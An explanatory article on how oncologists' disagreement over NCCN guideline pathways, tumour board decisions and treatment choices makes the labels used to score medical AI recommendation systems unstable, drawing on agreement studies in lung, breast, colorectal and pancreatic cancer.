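# Clinician disagreement over care pathways and the evaluation of medical AI

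## Guideline paths and the labels used to score medical AI

Some medical artificial intelligence (AI) systems now read a patient's record and recommend a treatment. Evaluators usually test such a system by counting how often its recommendations match those a specialist gave for the same patients. Each of the specialist's answers is called a label, and the specialist is called an annotator. This method works only if another competent annotator would have given the same labels. In cancer care, specialists who read the same record and follow the same guideline often choose different treatments, so the system's score depends partly on who wrote the labels.

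### The NCCN guidelines

Many American oncologists use the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of 33 US cancer centres. According to NCCN's *About Clinical Practice Guidelines*, 63 panels with more than 1,900 clinicians and researchers write and revise the guidelines, which apply to 97% of the cancers affecting US patients. Each guideline contains decision flowcharts, a discussion of the evidence and a list of references. The panels review every guideline at least once a year and hold extra meetings when a trial result or drug approval might change practice.

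Insurers use the guidelines too. In *The Room Where It Happens*, a teaching session for trainee oncologists, Flaig, Freedman-Cass and colleagues (2025) said that well over 85% of Americans have health plans that rely on the guidelines. A treatment's place in the flowchart can therefore determine whether a patient's plan will pay for it.

### A guideline as a tree

An evaluator can draw a guideline flowchart as a tree. Each decision point or recommendation is a node, the possible answers are its branches, and the terminal nodes are treatments. A patient's guideline path is the ordered series of nodes the patient passes through.

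A hypothetical 66-year-old woman has non-small cell lung cancer, the most common type of lung cancer. Her tumour measures 4.5 cm and has not spread. A much simplified path for her has four nodes.

| Node | Finding | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Tumour between 4 and 5 cm, no spread: stage 2A | Surgery or radiation therapy |
| Operability | The surgeon judges that she can safely have the operation | Surgery, with drugs before or after it |
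| Biomarkers | No EGFR or ALK alteration; high PD-L1 | Immunotherapy is an option |
| Treatment | Nivolumab and chemotherapy for three cycles, then surgery | End of the path |

Biomarkers are tumour features that help doctors choose drugs. Alterations in the genes EGFR and ALK make a tumour vulnerable to certain targeted drugs. The protein PD-L1 helps tumours escape the immune system, and the immunotherapy drug nivolumab works against this escape.

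A single different finding would change her treatment. If the surgeon judged the operation too dangerous, her path would lead to radiation therapy. If the laboratory found an EGFR mutation, she would have surgery followed by a targeted drug. In *Systemic Therapy in Early-Stage, Wild-Type Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, a lecture to NCCN's lung cancer congress, Owen (2025) advised against combining immunotherapy with these targeted drugs because the combination has proved toxic without a consistent benefit.

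The real flowchart is far larger, and it is not quite a tree. NCCN's *Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2024), a version since replaced, spreads the decisions over linked, numbered pages. Several pages lead to the same list of drugs for use around surgery, so branches that split can meet again. Converting the flowchart into a true tree requires copying the shared pages into every branch that reaches them.

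Footnotes are harder to convert. One allows surgery after drug treatment for selected patients whose cancer has spread to the lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, if they are fit and the spread is limited. A builder who drops the footnote removes a path the panel meant to keep. Hospitals have had the same problem in other fields. In The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, Micah Prochaska of the University of Chicago described how record systems had reduced a detailed guideline on blood transfusion to a prompt based on a single haemoglobin value.

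### Why one patient can have several defensible paths

A node often lists several treatments, and NCCN intends this. NCCN's *Development and Update of Guidelines* describes the recommendations as a range of options that lets clinicians choose for the individual patient. Often no published trial compares the alternatives directly, so the panels list them all. The order of the list doesn't indicate preference unless the panel specifies one. Some guidelines sort treatments into "preferred", "other recommended" and "useful in certain circumstances", but NCCN considers all the listed treatments appropriate.

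The invented patient has several treatment options. Owen listed four approved regimens that combine immunotherapy with chemotherapy before surgery, and all four trials accepted patients at her stage. One regimen stops at surgery and the other three continue the immunotherapy afterwards. Each trial compared its regimen with chemotherapy alone, so the trials don't show how the regimens compare with each other. She could also have surgery first and immunotherapy later. A 2026 review, *The Role of Immunotherapy in Resectable Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, treats all these schedules as established standards of care and lists the choice between immunotherapy before and after surgery among the unresolved questions.

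Recommendations also differ in strength. NCCN gives each one a category based on the quality of the evidence and the result of a panel vote.

| Category | Evidence | Share of the panel that votes for the treatment as appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level | At least 85% |
| 2A | Lower-level | At least 85% |
| 2B | Lower-level | At least 50%, but under 85% |
| 3 | Any level | At least 25%, with major disagreement |

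A recommendation with no stated category counts as 2A. Flaig and colleagues reported that most health plans pay for categories 1 and 2A, and some pay for 2B.

Few recommendations reach category 1. In the broadest recent count, *Category of evidence and consensus underlying National Comprehensive Cancer Network guidelines*, Desai and colleagues (2020) sorted 1,818 recommendations on staging, therapy and surveillance from the 2019 guidelines for the common cancers. They found 7% in category 1, 87% in 2A and 6% in 2B. The 2010 guidelines had 1,023 recommendations, 6% of them in category 1, so the share changed little while the number of recommendations grew. In 2019, the category 1 share was 10% for lung cancer therapy and zero for pancreatic cancer.

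Studies of newer drugs give higher figures. Cliff, Rome and colleagues (2023), in *National Comprehensive Cancer Network Guideline Recommendations of Cancer Drugs With Accelerated Approval*, examined 315 approved uses of 100 drugs and found 33% in category 1. Glaus, Meier and colleagues (October 2026), in *Comparator choice in clinical trials of cancer drugs and recommendation categories*, examined 110 approved uses. The average share in category 1 was 46% where a trial had compared the drug with standard treatment, and 3% where the trial had no comparison group. Both studies leave out staging and follow-up, where randomised trials are scarcer, which probably explains much of the gap between their figures and the 7% figure. The 7% figure is now seven years old, but it is the closer guide for a benchmark whose cases run from staging to treatment.

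The categories are also coarse. Cliff and colleagues pointed out that NCCN has published no threshold between high-level and lower-level evidence. Their example is two lymphoma drugs, both in category 2A: selinexor, tested in one trial of 134 patients with no comparison group, and ibrutinib, tested in thousands of patients across several randomised trials. A 2018 analysis by Liu and colleagues, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *How good is the evidence underlying NCCN treatment guidelines?*, found that even in category 1, 31 of 143 recommendations were based on low-quality or inconsistent evidence.

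The panel votes on whether a treatment is appropriate, so four competing regimens can each win 85% of the vote. Two oncologists who accept all four results can still prescribe different drugs. "Uniform consensus" in category 2A therefore doesn't mean that two annotators will write the same label.

Some branch points depend on clinicians' judgement. In the 2024 lung guideline, the non-surgical branch includes patients who decline surgery and those whose surgical risk is high "as determined by thoracic surgeon". For locally advanced tumours, Guideline Central's *Multidisciplinary Management and Resectability of Locally Advanced Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2024) recommends that surgeons, medical oncologists and radiation oncologists discuss together whether removing the tumour is feasible and appropriate, and two such teams may disagree. NCCN also lets its panels leave out situations they expect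 in 5% of cases or fewer, and it expects clinicians who use its guidelines to apply independent medical judgement.

### How a case and a label become a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled test cases and a rule for comparing answers with the labels. Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025) built one for cancer guidelines in *CancerGUIDE*. In the simplest design, the evaluator gives the AI system a patient's record and compares its recommendation with the label. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the two match, so a system that matches the label in 80 of 100 cases has an accuracy of 80%.

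Suppose the annotator's label for the invented patient is nivolumab and chemotherapy followed by surgery. The AI system recommends pembrolizumab, another immunotherapy drug, with chemotherapy before surgery and pembrolizumab alone afterwards. It earns no point, although its answer is one of the four approved regimens. A system that recommended a targeted drug for a tumour without the matching mutation would also earn no point, and that answer could harm the patient. Both answers lower the accuracy figure by the same amount. A system that happens to share the annotator's habits also scores higher.

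### Why "reference standard" is the safer term

Machine-learning researchers often call their labels "ground truth". The phrase suits questions that a test can settle. For example, a biopsy can confirm that a spot on the lung is cancer, and NCCN's patient guide *Early and Locally Advanced Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2025) describes it as the only way to do so. No such test exists for the choice of treatment, because the patient follows one path and nobody sees how she would have fared on another. Her outcome is weak evidence of whether the choice was right, since even the best available treatment fails some patients.

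"Reference standard" means the procedure that produced the labels: who the annotators were, what they read, which guideline they followed and how they resolved conflicts. An accuracy of 80% means 80% agreement with the labels from that procedure. The description should include the guideline's version, because guidelines change quickly and a label that was correct when it was written can be out of date a year later. NCCN's lung guideline was at version 3.2025 in January 2025, and *Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer, Version 4.2026, NCCN Clinical Practice Guidelines In Oncology* (Riely, Wood and colleagues, 2026) presented a newer version in April 2026.

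Labels can be unstable even when they describe cells visible under a microscope. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses the plasma cells that pathologists count in bone marrow to diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The diagnosis requires that at least 10% of the cells be abnormal plasma cells, and experienced specialists classify borderline cells differently. In Gitau's view, each specialist applies a slightly different version of a professional standard that nobody has fully written down, so when two disagree, neither is simply wrong. Labels from one annotator reflect that person's version of the standard, while a majority vote hides which cells were borderline. Gitau argues that 94% accuracy against such labels is a real result, but does not mean that the system matches clinical reality 94% of the time.

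The argument is conceptual and comes from a single imaging task. It seems to apply more strongly to treatment than to identifying cells, since further laboratory work can sometimes settle what a cell is. But it has limits, because an annotator who labels a 4.5 cm tumour with no spread as stage 3A instead of 2A has made a mistake.

### Three reasons a label can look wrong

An evaluator can check how stable the labels are by having two annotators label the same cases independently. Inter-annotator agreement is how often, or how closely, they give the same answer. Some of this agreement is due to chance. If nine in ten patients at a clinic have surgery, two annotators who guessed "surgery" nine times in ten would agree on most cases without reading the records. Kappa measures subtract the agreement expected by chance. Gitau proposes requiring such figures before interpreting any claim about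 a system's performance.

Two colleagues from one department may share a habit that other hospitals reject, so high agreement does not prove the labels correct. When agreement is low, the cause may be a slip, missing information or a real difference of judgement. Each calls for a different response, but the level of agreement does not show which is the cause.

**A slip** is an error that the annotator would correct on a second look. For example, an annotator might read 4.5 cm as 5.4 cm and place the fictional patient in stage 2B. Her path then contains a wrong node, though it may still end in the same treatment. If an annotator overlooks an EGFR mutation in the pathology report and recommends immunotherapy, the treatment is wrong as well.

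**Missing information** causes disagreement even between careful annotators. Suppose the record contains no EGFR result. One annotator assumes the test was negative and chooses immunotherapy, while the other writes that the patient needs the test first. The second answer follows current advice. Owen named PD-L1, EGFR and ALK as the minimum tests for every patient who will have drug treatment before surgery, and *Precision Perioperative Treatment for Resectable Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* reports the same emphasis on early testing in NCCN's 2026 recommendations. But if a benchmark accepts only named treatments, the annotator cannot answer "test first" and must guess. This disagreement is reducible, meaning that more information or a clearer question would remove it.

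**A real difference of judgement** remains when the annotators have the same facts and have made no error. Otte, Salloch and colleagues (2017), in *Treatment recommendations within the leeway of clinical guidelines*, interviewed 14 oncologists at two German university hospitals about a written case of a 64-year-old man with heart disease, lung disease and pancreatic cancer that surgeons could not remove. One group recommended FOLFIRINOX, an aggressive combination of drugs, in the hope of shrinking the tumour enough for surgery. A second group preferred gemcitabine, a milder drug, to protect his quality of life. Of the remaining two, one advised supportive care only and the other advised exploratory surgery first. Members of the first group considered the patient relatively young, while an oncologist in the second described him as "not the youngest". Both drug treatments were within the guidelines,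 which the participants rated the second most important influence on their decisions.

Fourteen interviews about one patient cannot show how common such splits are, and six of the participants were still in specialist training. It is also hard to tell how much of the disagreement came from judgement and how much from missing information. The case description called the patient's general condition "slightly diminished" but gave no score on the standard scale of physical fitness, which American guidelines use to decide who should receive the aggressive combination. It also omitted the patient's wishes, which the oncologists ranked above every other factor. Some of the 14 might have answered differently if they had known both.

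## How often oncologists choose differently for the same patient

To find out how common such disagreement is, researchers give the same cases to many specialists, who answer without seeing one another's choices.

### Ten patients before eleven Dutch tumour boards

In *Variation Between Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards in Clinical Staging and Treatment Recommendations*, Hoeijmakers, Heineman and colleagues (2020) tested eleven Dutch tumour boards, which are meetings of cancer specialists from several disciplines who recommend treatment for individual patients. Each board considered the same ten people with stage 3A non-small cell lung cancer. At this stage the tumour may be large, may have grown into nearby structures or may have reached lymph nodes in the chest, but it has not spread to distant organs.

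The researchers chose ten difficult cases in which both stage and treatment were open to debate. All the patients had undergone surgery in 2014 or 2015. Each board received the history, test reports and scans from before treatment, and discussed one or two patients at a time in its ordinary weekly meeting.

On average, two boards recommended the same kind of treatment for the same patient 57.3% of the time. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, is 0.43 in the results table and 0.44 in the abstract. None of the ten patients received the same recommendation from all 11 boards. The recommendations for five of these patients show the range of disagreement.

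| Patient | Stage assigned (number of boards) | Surgery first | Drugs or radiation, then surgery | Chemotherapy and radiation, no surgery | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3A (11) | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3A (7), 3B (4) | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 3A (11) | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 3A (9), 3B (2) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 (4), 2 (5), 3A (2) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

All 11 boards placed patients 3 and 8 in stage 3A but disagreed on how to treat each of them, so the stage cannot explain the disagreement. In the guideline, this means the boards took different paths from the same staging node. Hoeijmakers and colleagues found such variation within a single stage for every patient. For patient 10, the boards chose three different stages, yet nine of them recommended surgery, so paths through different staging nodes mostly led to the same treatment.

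The 57.3% figure understates the disagreement in one respect, because the researchers merged similar treatments before counting. For example, they counted seven boards as agreeing on patient 6 because all seven wanted some treatment before surgery, although three chose chemotherapy, three chose chemotherapy with radiation, and one chose radiation alone.

In another respect, the figure may overstate the disagreement. In 83 of 108 fresh reviews the board asked for more tests, so many of the treatment recommendations were provisional. The boards might have agreed more once the results came back.

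Some of the disagreement may also have been error. The researchers worked out the next step under the Dutch guideline for each case, and the boards proposed it in 79 of 110 reviews. The researchers thought that three patients might each have missed the best treatment because of one board's advice, which in two cases left out surgery. Their opinion is not fully independent, since the team included lung surgeons and had selected only patients who had been operated on.

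### Sixty Danish cases

Danish boards agreed more often on a broader set of cases. Rasmussen and colleagues (2024) wrote 60 fictitious lung cancer cases with scans and sent them to the boards of four university hospitals. Gouliaev, Szejniuk and colleagues (2025) report in *Discrepancies in regional lung cancer multidisciplinary team decisions can be reduced* that the boards disagreed on 16 of the 60 cases (27%).

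The Danish and Dutch percentages are not directly comparable. The Danish figure counts cases in which the four boards failed to agree, while the Dutch one counts pairs of boards. The Danish comparison was also coarser because it covered only the stage and whether to aim for a cure. Two boards that both aim for a cure may still choose different treatments.

Agreement was again lowest for stage 3. Across all 60 cases, Rasmussen and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.72 on whether the cancer was curable. For the cases that all four boards placed in stage 3, the kappa for the aim of treatment was 0.32. There were too few of these cases for a firm estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.27, which is less agreement than expected by chance, to 0.97.

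### Agreement depends on how firm the guideline is

In *Heterogeneity of treatment preferences in the absence of guideline recommendations*, Soff, Benz and colleagues (2025) directly compared firm and open recommendations. They invited all 314 colorectal cancer centres that the German Cancer Society had certified in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Of these, 123 responded and 107 completed the questions about chemotherapy after surgery.

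Two of the cases were controls, for which the German guideline makes a strong recommendation supported by randomised trials. For a small rectal tumour that had not spread to the lymph nodes, 98% of centres followed the guideline and chose no chemotherapy. For a colon cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, 94% chose a chemotherapy combination containing oxaliplatin, as the guideline recommends.

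The other five cases had weak or open recommendations. One was a 68-year-old whose colon tumour had grown through the outer lining of the bowel but had not reached the lymph nodes. For this patient, 33% of centres chose no chemotherapy, 28% a single drug and 39% a combination. Centres agreed more about a 73-year-old with a less advanced tumour, although the guideline also leaves that choice open, and 81% would have given no chemotherapy.

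Breast cancer shows the same pattern with real patients and the NCCN guideline. After surgery for the most common type, which grows in response to hormones, patients usually take hormone-blocking drugs, and the oncologist must decide whether to add chemotherapy. A laboratory test called Oncotype DX can help by measuring the activity of 21 genes in the tumour and giving a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a greater risk that the cancer will return.

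*How to Tackle Discordance in Adjuvant Chemotherapy Recommendations by Using Oncotype DX* (Boér, Kaposi and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 201 consecutive patients at Hungary's National Institute of Oncology who had taken the Oncotype DX test. Five invited specialists and the treating oncologists made recommendations without the test score, and the study compared these with recommendations that took it into account. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.37 without the score and 0.75 with it.

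The NCCN guideline uses the score, menopausal status and lymph node findings to sort these patients into three groups. The invited specialists were unanimous for 98% of patients in the group where the guideline recommends chemotherapy, 89% where it does not, and 36% where it recommends only considering it. Knowing the score improved agreement only a little in this last group, raising kappa from 0.25 to 0.38.

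Before the score, the treating oncologists agreed with the invited specialists about as little as the specialists agreed with one another (average kappa 0.38 and 0.34). An evaluator who uses the treating doctor's recommendation as the label is therefore still relying on one opinion among several.

Licata, Viale and colleagues (2023), in *Oncotype DX results increase concordance in adjuvant chemotherapy recommendations*, had already found a similar rise in agreement with more oncologists and fewer patients. Sixteen breast cancer specialists in Italy and the United States assessed 30 patients picked at random from a hospital database. Before the test result, kappa was 0.47 and recommendations conflicted in 27% of cases. With the result, kappa rose to 0.85 and conflicts fell to 7%.

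One patient, aged 41, had a 2.1 cm tumour and no cancer in her lymph nodes. Before seeing her score of 24, eight of 16 oncologists recommended chemotherapy and eight advised against it, none with absolute certainty. After seeing it, 14 recommended chemotherapy. Under the NCCN rules that Boér and colleagues applied, chemotherapy was an option to consider for her rather than a firm recommendation, so the oncologists agreed more closely than the guideline required.

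In both breast cancer studies, a single laboratory result removed most of the disagreement. The disagreement that remained in the Hungarian study was concentrated where the guideline leaves the decision to the clinician.

Specialists also disagree where no trial has settled the question. *Timing of Initiation of Palliative Chemotherapy in Asymptomatic Patients* (Augustinus, van Laarhoven and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 78 oncologists from 15 countries who specialize in pancreatic cancer. They were given nine versions of a patient whose cancer had spread but who felt well, and asked whether to start chemotherapy at once or wait until symptoms appeared or the cancer grew. By the usual labels for kappa, agreement was only "slight" or "fair" in six versions. It was near complete in two versions where the patient had already waited six weeks and the cancer had grown, with more than 90% choosing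 to start treatment.

### Two boards reading the same genetic data

When a patient has no standard treatment left, a molecular tumour board looks for drugs that might work against the genetic changes in the patient's tumour. Rieke, de Bortoli and colleagues (2022), in *Feasibility and outcome of reproducible clinical interpretation of high-dimensional molecular data*, compared the boards in Heidelberg and Berlin, which had independently assessed identical data on 40 patients between 2016 and 2018. A typical patient's data listed about 300 molecular changes. The Heidelberg board found a median of three treatment options per patient, and the Berlin board found two.

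The two lists overlapped by 66% on average, measured by the overlap coefficient, which conventionally divides the number of shared options by the length of the shorter list. This measure is lenient because two boards count as agreeing fully when one lists two drugs and the other lists the same two and a third. The boards agreed more often on single drugs and when clinical studies supported the choice. Of the 25 drug combinations that either board recommended, only one appeared on both lists.

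Patients who received a treatment that both boards had recommended lived longer than the others. This does not prove that agreement identifies the right treatment, because the treatments were not assigned at random and the boards agreed more often where the evidence was stronger.

### Why the answers differ

The lung boards often disagreed about staging. The Dutch boards disagreed on the extent of the main tumour in eight of ten patients, most often because they could not tell from the scans whether it had invaded a neighbouring structure. They disagreed on lymph node involvement in seven. In Denmark, two of the disputed cases involved a little fluid around the lung that nobody had tested for cancer cells. Some specialists called the disease stage 3A and others stage 4A, which usually rules out a cure.

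Readers can disagree about what a scan shows. *Reliability of 18F-FDG PET/CT for post-treatment surveillance of non-small cell lung cancer* reports that pairs of teams independently read 150 follow-up scans and disagreed on 31 of them (kappa 0.55). The teams were looking for recurrent cancer, so the result gives only a rough idea of disagreement at first staging. Still, an annotator who works from the images faces the same kind of uncertainty, while one who works from a radiologist's written conclusion adopts that radiologist's answer.

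**Missing facts** can prevent specialists from agreeing on treatment. When Danish specialists later met to discuss 15 of the disputed cases, they could not agree on the aim of treatment in three because the case omitted the patient's performance status, a fitness score that the German pancreatic cancer case also lacked. Oncologists usually measure it on the Eastern Cooperative Oncology Group (ECOG) scale, which runs from 0 for a fully active person to 4 for one who is completely disabled. According to Gouliaev and colleagues, doctors rarely offer curative treatment to lung cancer patients who score above 1.

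A description of the patient's daily life may not be enough for clinicians to agree on performance status. Datta, Ghosal and colleagues (2019), in *How do clinicians rate patient's performance status using the ECOG performance scale?*, asked 72 clinicians at a cancer hospital in Kolkata to score 12 written cases. The clinicians had the scale in front of them, but their agreement was low (kappa 0.167). Depending on the case, between 19.4% and 56.9% of them matched the reference score agreed by three oncologists on the research team. They also tended to score women as less fit, and to score patients as fitter when the description gave them appealing traits, such as being a grandfather who looks after his grandchildren.

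This disagreement is probably close to the worst case, because a third of the raters were nurses and the group averaged only 4.4 years in oncology. Datta and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two oncologists assessed 209 consecutive patients and reached a kappa of 0.914. The contrast suggests that short written descriptions cause some of the disagreement, though the two studies also used different kinds of raters. Benchmark builders who have the treating team's score should include it in the case, because annotators who have to infer it may base their choices on different scores.

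Otte and colleagues assumed that their pancreatic cancer patient would score between 1 and 2. American guidelines supported aggressive combinations for scores of 0 or 1, so he was on the boundary. Doctors who preferred the milder drug doubted that he could tolerate more aggressive treatment.

**Local availability** affects what a board will propose. Gouliaev and colleagues note that some Danish centres already offered immunotherapy with chemotherapy before lung surgery, while others did not yet. A board has good reason to recommend treatments its hospital can deliver, but its answer is then a poor label for a test of what the guideline recommends, unless the case states which treatments are available.

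Local custom may have a similar effect. In the pancreatic cancer survey, Dutch oncologists differed significantly from those elsewhere in seven of the nine versions, and more of them wanted to wait. Augustinus and colleagues suggest that a Dutch trial of delayed treatment had made the idea familiar.

**Attitude to risk** is harder to observe, but the breast cancer studies show that individual oncologists consistently lean towards or away from chemotherapy. In the study by Licata and colleagues, before the test result, one specialist recommended chemotherapy for 27% of the 30 patients and another for 77%. Recently qualified oncologists recommended it 62% of the time and senior ones 44%. In the Hungarian study, oncologists' rates ranged from 37% to 75%. An evaluator who hired only the most cautious of these specialists would get very different labels for the same patients than one who hired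 only the most aggressive.

None of these studies measured attitudes to risk directly, and a leaning can also come from training or from a different reading of the trials. The interviews contain some clues. In Kolkata, a trainee who could not decide between a score of 1 and 2 recorded 2, "to be on the safe side", which makes a patient less likely to receive intensive treatment. In Germany, the oncologists who chose the milder drug thought the tumour unlikely to shrink enough for surgery. Some of the German oncologists also said that guidelines describe a standard patient and that the trials of the aggressive combination had enrolled younger and healthier people, so each doctor had to decide how far those results applied to a 64-year-old with heart disease.

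### The same clinician asked twice

Clinicians also disagree with themselves. Licata and colleagues reported an "intraobserver" kappa of 0.40, but this mainly reflects how far new information changed the oncologists' minds rather than their consistency, because they answered first without the test score and again about two weeks later with it. They changed 142 of 480 recommendations (30%), dropping chemotherapy in 94 and adding it in 48. Some of these changes may have been simple inconsistency, but the study's design makes it impossible to tell which.

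The 0.40 is still a reason for caution about any label that comes from a single reading, because such a label depends on what the annotator knew that day. Here, one further test result reversed almost a third of the answers. If an AI system receives the result and the annotator did not, we can infer little about the system from a mismatch between them.

To measure how inconsistent clinicians are, researchers must ask the same clinician to judge the same facts again, after enough time to forget the first answer. Fahed, Darsaut and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring clinical uncertainty and equipoise by applying the agreement study methodology*, say that researchers rarely do this for treatment decisions. In their own example, from stroke care, clinicians decided whether each of 41 patients should have a procedure to remove a clot from a brain artery. For seven of the patients, at least five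 of 20 clinicians later reversed their own decision.

In a study of pelvic fractures, *A computed tomography based survey study investigating the agreement*, clinicians decided in three separate rounds whether to operate. The average kappa for each clinician's agreement with their own answers across rounds was 0.58 for experienced clinicians and 0.51 for inexperienced ones. This agreement varied widely between hospitals and was almost perfect at one of them.

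The nearest equivalent in cancer care is *Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment*, which concerns the quality of treatment plans rather than the choice of treatment. A radiation oncologist and a medical physicist each scored 65 radiation plans twice.

| Type of score | Oncologist repeated own answer | Physicist repeated own answer | Median agreement between two different people |
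|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 40.0% | 52.3% | 27.7% |
| Broad category | 70.8% | 89.2% | 58.5% |
| One of two verdicts | 86.2% | 96.2% | 78.5% |

These figures give a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement between readers comes from each reader's own inconsistency. Two readers with identical opinions would disagree on about 14% of the two-way verdicts if both were as inconsistent as this oncologist, and on about 4% if both were as consistent as the physicist. The typical pair disagreed on 21.5%. Inconsistency could therefore account for between a fifth and two-thirds of the disagreement, and two people are too few to narrow the range.

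*Pathology review in cancer research* points out that researchers who collect only one reading from each specialist cannot separate inconsistency from real differences of perception. The Dutch, Danish and breast cancer studies have this limit because none repeated a case with the same people and the same facts. An evaluator also cannot assume that one annotator's labels record a settled opinion, so a system could lose a point for giving the answer that the same annotator would have given a month later.

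### What hard cases and paper patients cannot show

The Dutch study used difficult cases from a single stage of lung cancer, and Hoeijmakers and colleagues warned against applying its 43% rate of disagreement between two boards to every patient a board discusses. Studies like this often select cases deliberately. In the stroke study, for example, about a third of the patients clearly qualified for the procedure, a third clearly did not, and a third fell between. Fahed and colleagues compare this to testing a weighing scale with a wide range of weights. The method shows whether clinicians' decisions are repeatable, but not how often doctors see hard cases.

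The Hungarian study comes closer to ordinary practice because it included consecutive patients. But all of them had taken the genomic test, which is most useful when the decision is uncertain, so patients who clearly needed chemotherapy, or clearly had reason to avoid it, were probably less common than in an ordinary clinic.

Specialists who judge a written case also cannot examine the patient, wait for another test, or hear the patient refuse treatment. In the Hungarian study, the treating oncologists recommended chemotherapy to 61 patients after seeing the score, and 15 of those patients refused it. Specialists can disagree about a written case because they make different assumptions about the missing information. Giving them all the same summary can also hide disagreement, because two doctors in a clinic might take different histories from the same patient.

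Who answers also matters. Only 36% of the centres that Soff and colleagues analysed discussed the cases in a full board meeting. At the rest, one person answered for the board, though the two groups showed no consistent difference. Augustinus and colleagues heard from 27% of the oncologists they invited, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Taking part can also change behaviour. Hoeijmakers and colleagues thought their boards might have followed the guidelines more closely than usual.

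These limits matter less for building a benchmark than for studying hospitals. Like participants in studies of written cases, benchmark annotators read a record, never meet the patient and often have to answer without further tests. Those studies are therefore a reasonable guide to how annotators will behave, if the benchmark's cases are about as difficult and its annotators have similar experience.

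The lung cancer figures are also dated, because the Dutch boards met in 2017 and 2018, before immunotherapy became a standard option before or after lung surgery. Hoeijmakers and colleagues expected the new drugs to increase variation between boards by giving each board more treatments to choose from.

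## Deciding what the label should record

Annotators can also disagree because they are answering different questions. One oncologist writes down the treatment she would choose, while another writes down the one the guideline supports. A benchmark builder can prevent such disagreements by deciding what the label should record before anyone reads a case.

### Treatment given, board decision or guideline path

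For a real patient, the label could record the treatment they received, the tumour board's recommendation or the path the guideline supports. These can differ even when nobody has made a mistake. For example, the invented lung cancer patient's hospital might not offer immunotherapy before surgery, and she might refuse further treatment after the operation.

| Label | What it would record for her | What else influences it |
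|---|---|---|
| Guideline path | Nivolumab and chemotherapy, then surgery | The annotator's reading of the guideline |
| Board decision | Surgery, then chemotherapy and immunotherapy | The board's members and the treatments its hospital offers |
| Treatment given | Surgery alone | Her wishes, the cost and anything that happened after the meeting |

Evaluators have mostly used the board's decision as the label. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* (Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 studies that compared a computer system's advice with a human decision or an established standard. According to its table, 18 studies used a board's decision, eight used the decisions of physicians outside a named board, four used the treatment given and one used a guideline. The pooled agreement rate of about 73% is hard to interpret because each kind of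 label measures something different.

A recent benchmark, *OpenTumorBoard* (2026), also uses the board's decision as its label. An AI judge rates the system's conclusion from 1 to 5 against that decision. The judge is instructed to treat any decision the board did not make as an alteration rather than as added value, so a system could lose marks for suggesting a useful test that the board overlooked.

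*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) used two kinds of label for the same 30 patients, selected from people who had undergone surgery for pancreatic, stomach or bowel cancer at one German hospital. A surgical oncologist worked out what the German guidelines recommended for each patient after the operation. The researchers gave ChatGPT the guidelines and a summary of each case, asked three times for a recommendation and used the majority answer.

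ChatGPT and the board each fully matched the guideline label in 21 of the 30 cases (70%), but not always in the same cases.

| | Board matched the guideline label | Board departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT matched the guideline label | 17 | 4 |
| ChatGPT departed from it | 4 | 5 |

ChatGPT's accuracy is 70% when the guideline is the label. If the board's decision were the label instead, the four cases in which only ChatGPT followed the guideline would become errors, and the five in which both ChatGPT and the board departed from it could be correct or incorrect. Accuracy would then be between 57% and 73%, assuming that two answers that match the guideline also match each other.

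ChatGPT and the board often departed from the guideline in the same cases. Four of ChatGPT's five major deviations, meaning differences in the main treatment strategy, were in cases where the board had also departed from the guideline. Krollmann and colleagues think that many of these cases were complex or left room for discretion. A board may also know about frailty or other illnesses that the written summary omits, so its departures from the guideline are not necessarily errors.

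The guideline label has weaknesses too. A single oncologist wrote it, and the German bowel cancer guideline sometimes allows either chemotherapy or observation after surgery. ChatGPT matched the label in only five of ten bowel cancer cases, compared with eight of ten for each of the other cancers. Across the individual runs, six of the 14 major deviations were recommendations for treatment that the guideline made optional. Some of ChatGPT's apparent errors may therefore have been acceptable answers. The sample is also small. With 30 patients, an observed rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 83%.

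When a tumour board and an AI system disagree, the board's decision is not always better. *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?*, an article in the European Society for Medical Oncology's *Daily Reporter*, describes a 2026 study of 106 cases at a hospital in Hyderabad. ChatGPT and the board agreed fully in 54.7% of cases and partly in 33%. When they agreed only partly, the assessors preferred ChatGPT's answer more often than the board's (19.8% of all cases against 13.2%). These preferences are also opinions, but they are a reason not to count every departure from a board's decision as a mistake.

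The treatment given is often the easiest label to collect, because hospitals already record it, but it also reflects circumstances that a benchmark case may leave out. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient with stage 3 lung cancer and active tuberculosis. The doctors gave tuberculosis drugs before chemotherapy and radiation, because starting the standard cancer treatment at once might have let the infection spread rapidly. If a benchmark used this treatment as the label but left the tuberculosis out of the case, a system that recommended the standard treatment would be marked wrong.

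*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark, built from 1,586 decision points in NCCN guidelines and 419 published reports of patients with bowel cancer. Labels for the decision points come from the guidelines, while the label for each published case is the treatment the doctors gave. The researchers tested nine AI models released between June 2025 and April 2026. For 35.7% of the guideline items and 66.4% of the published cases, none of the models answered correctly.

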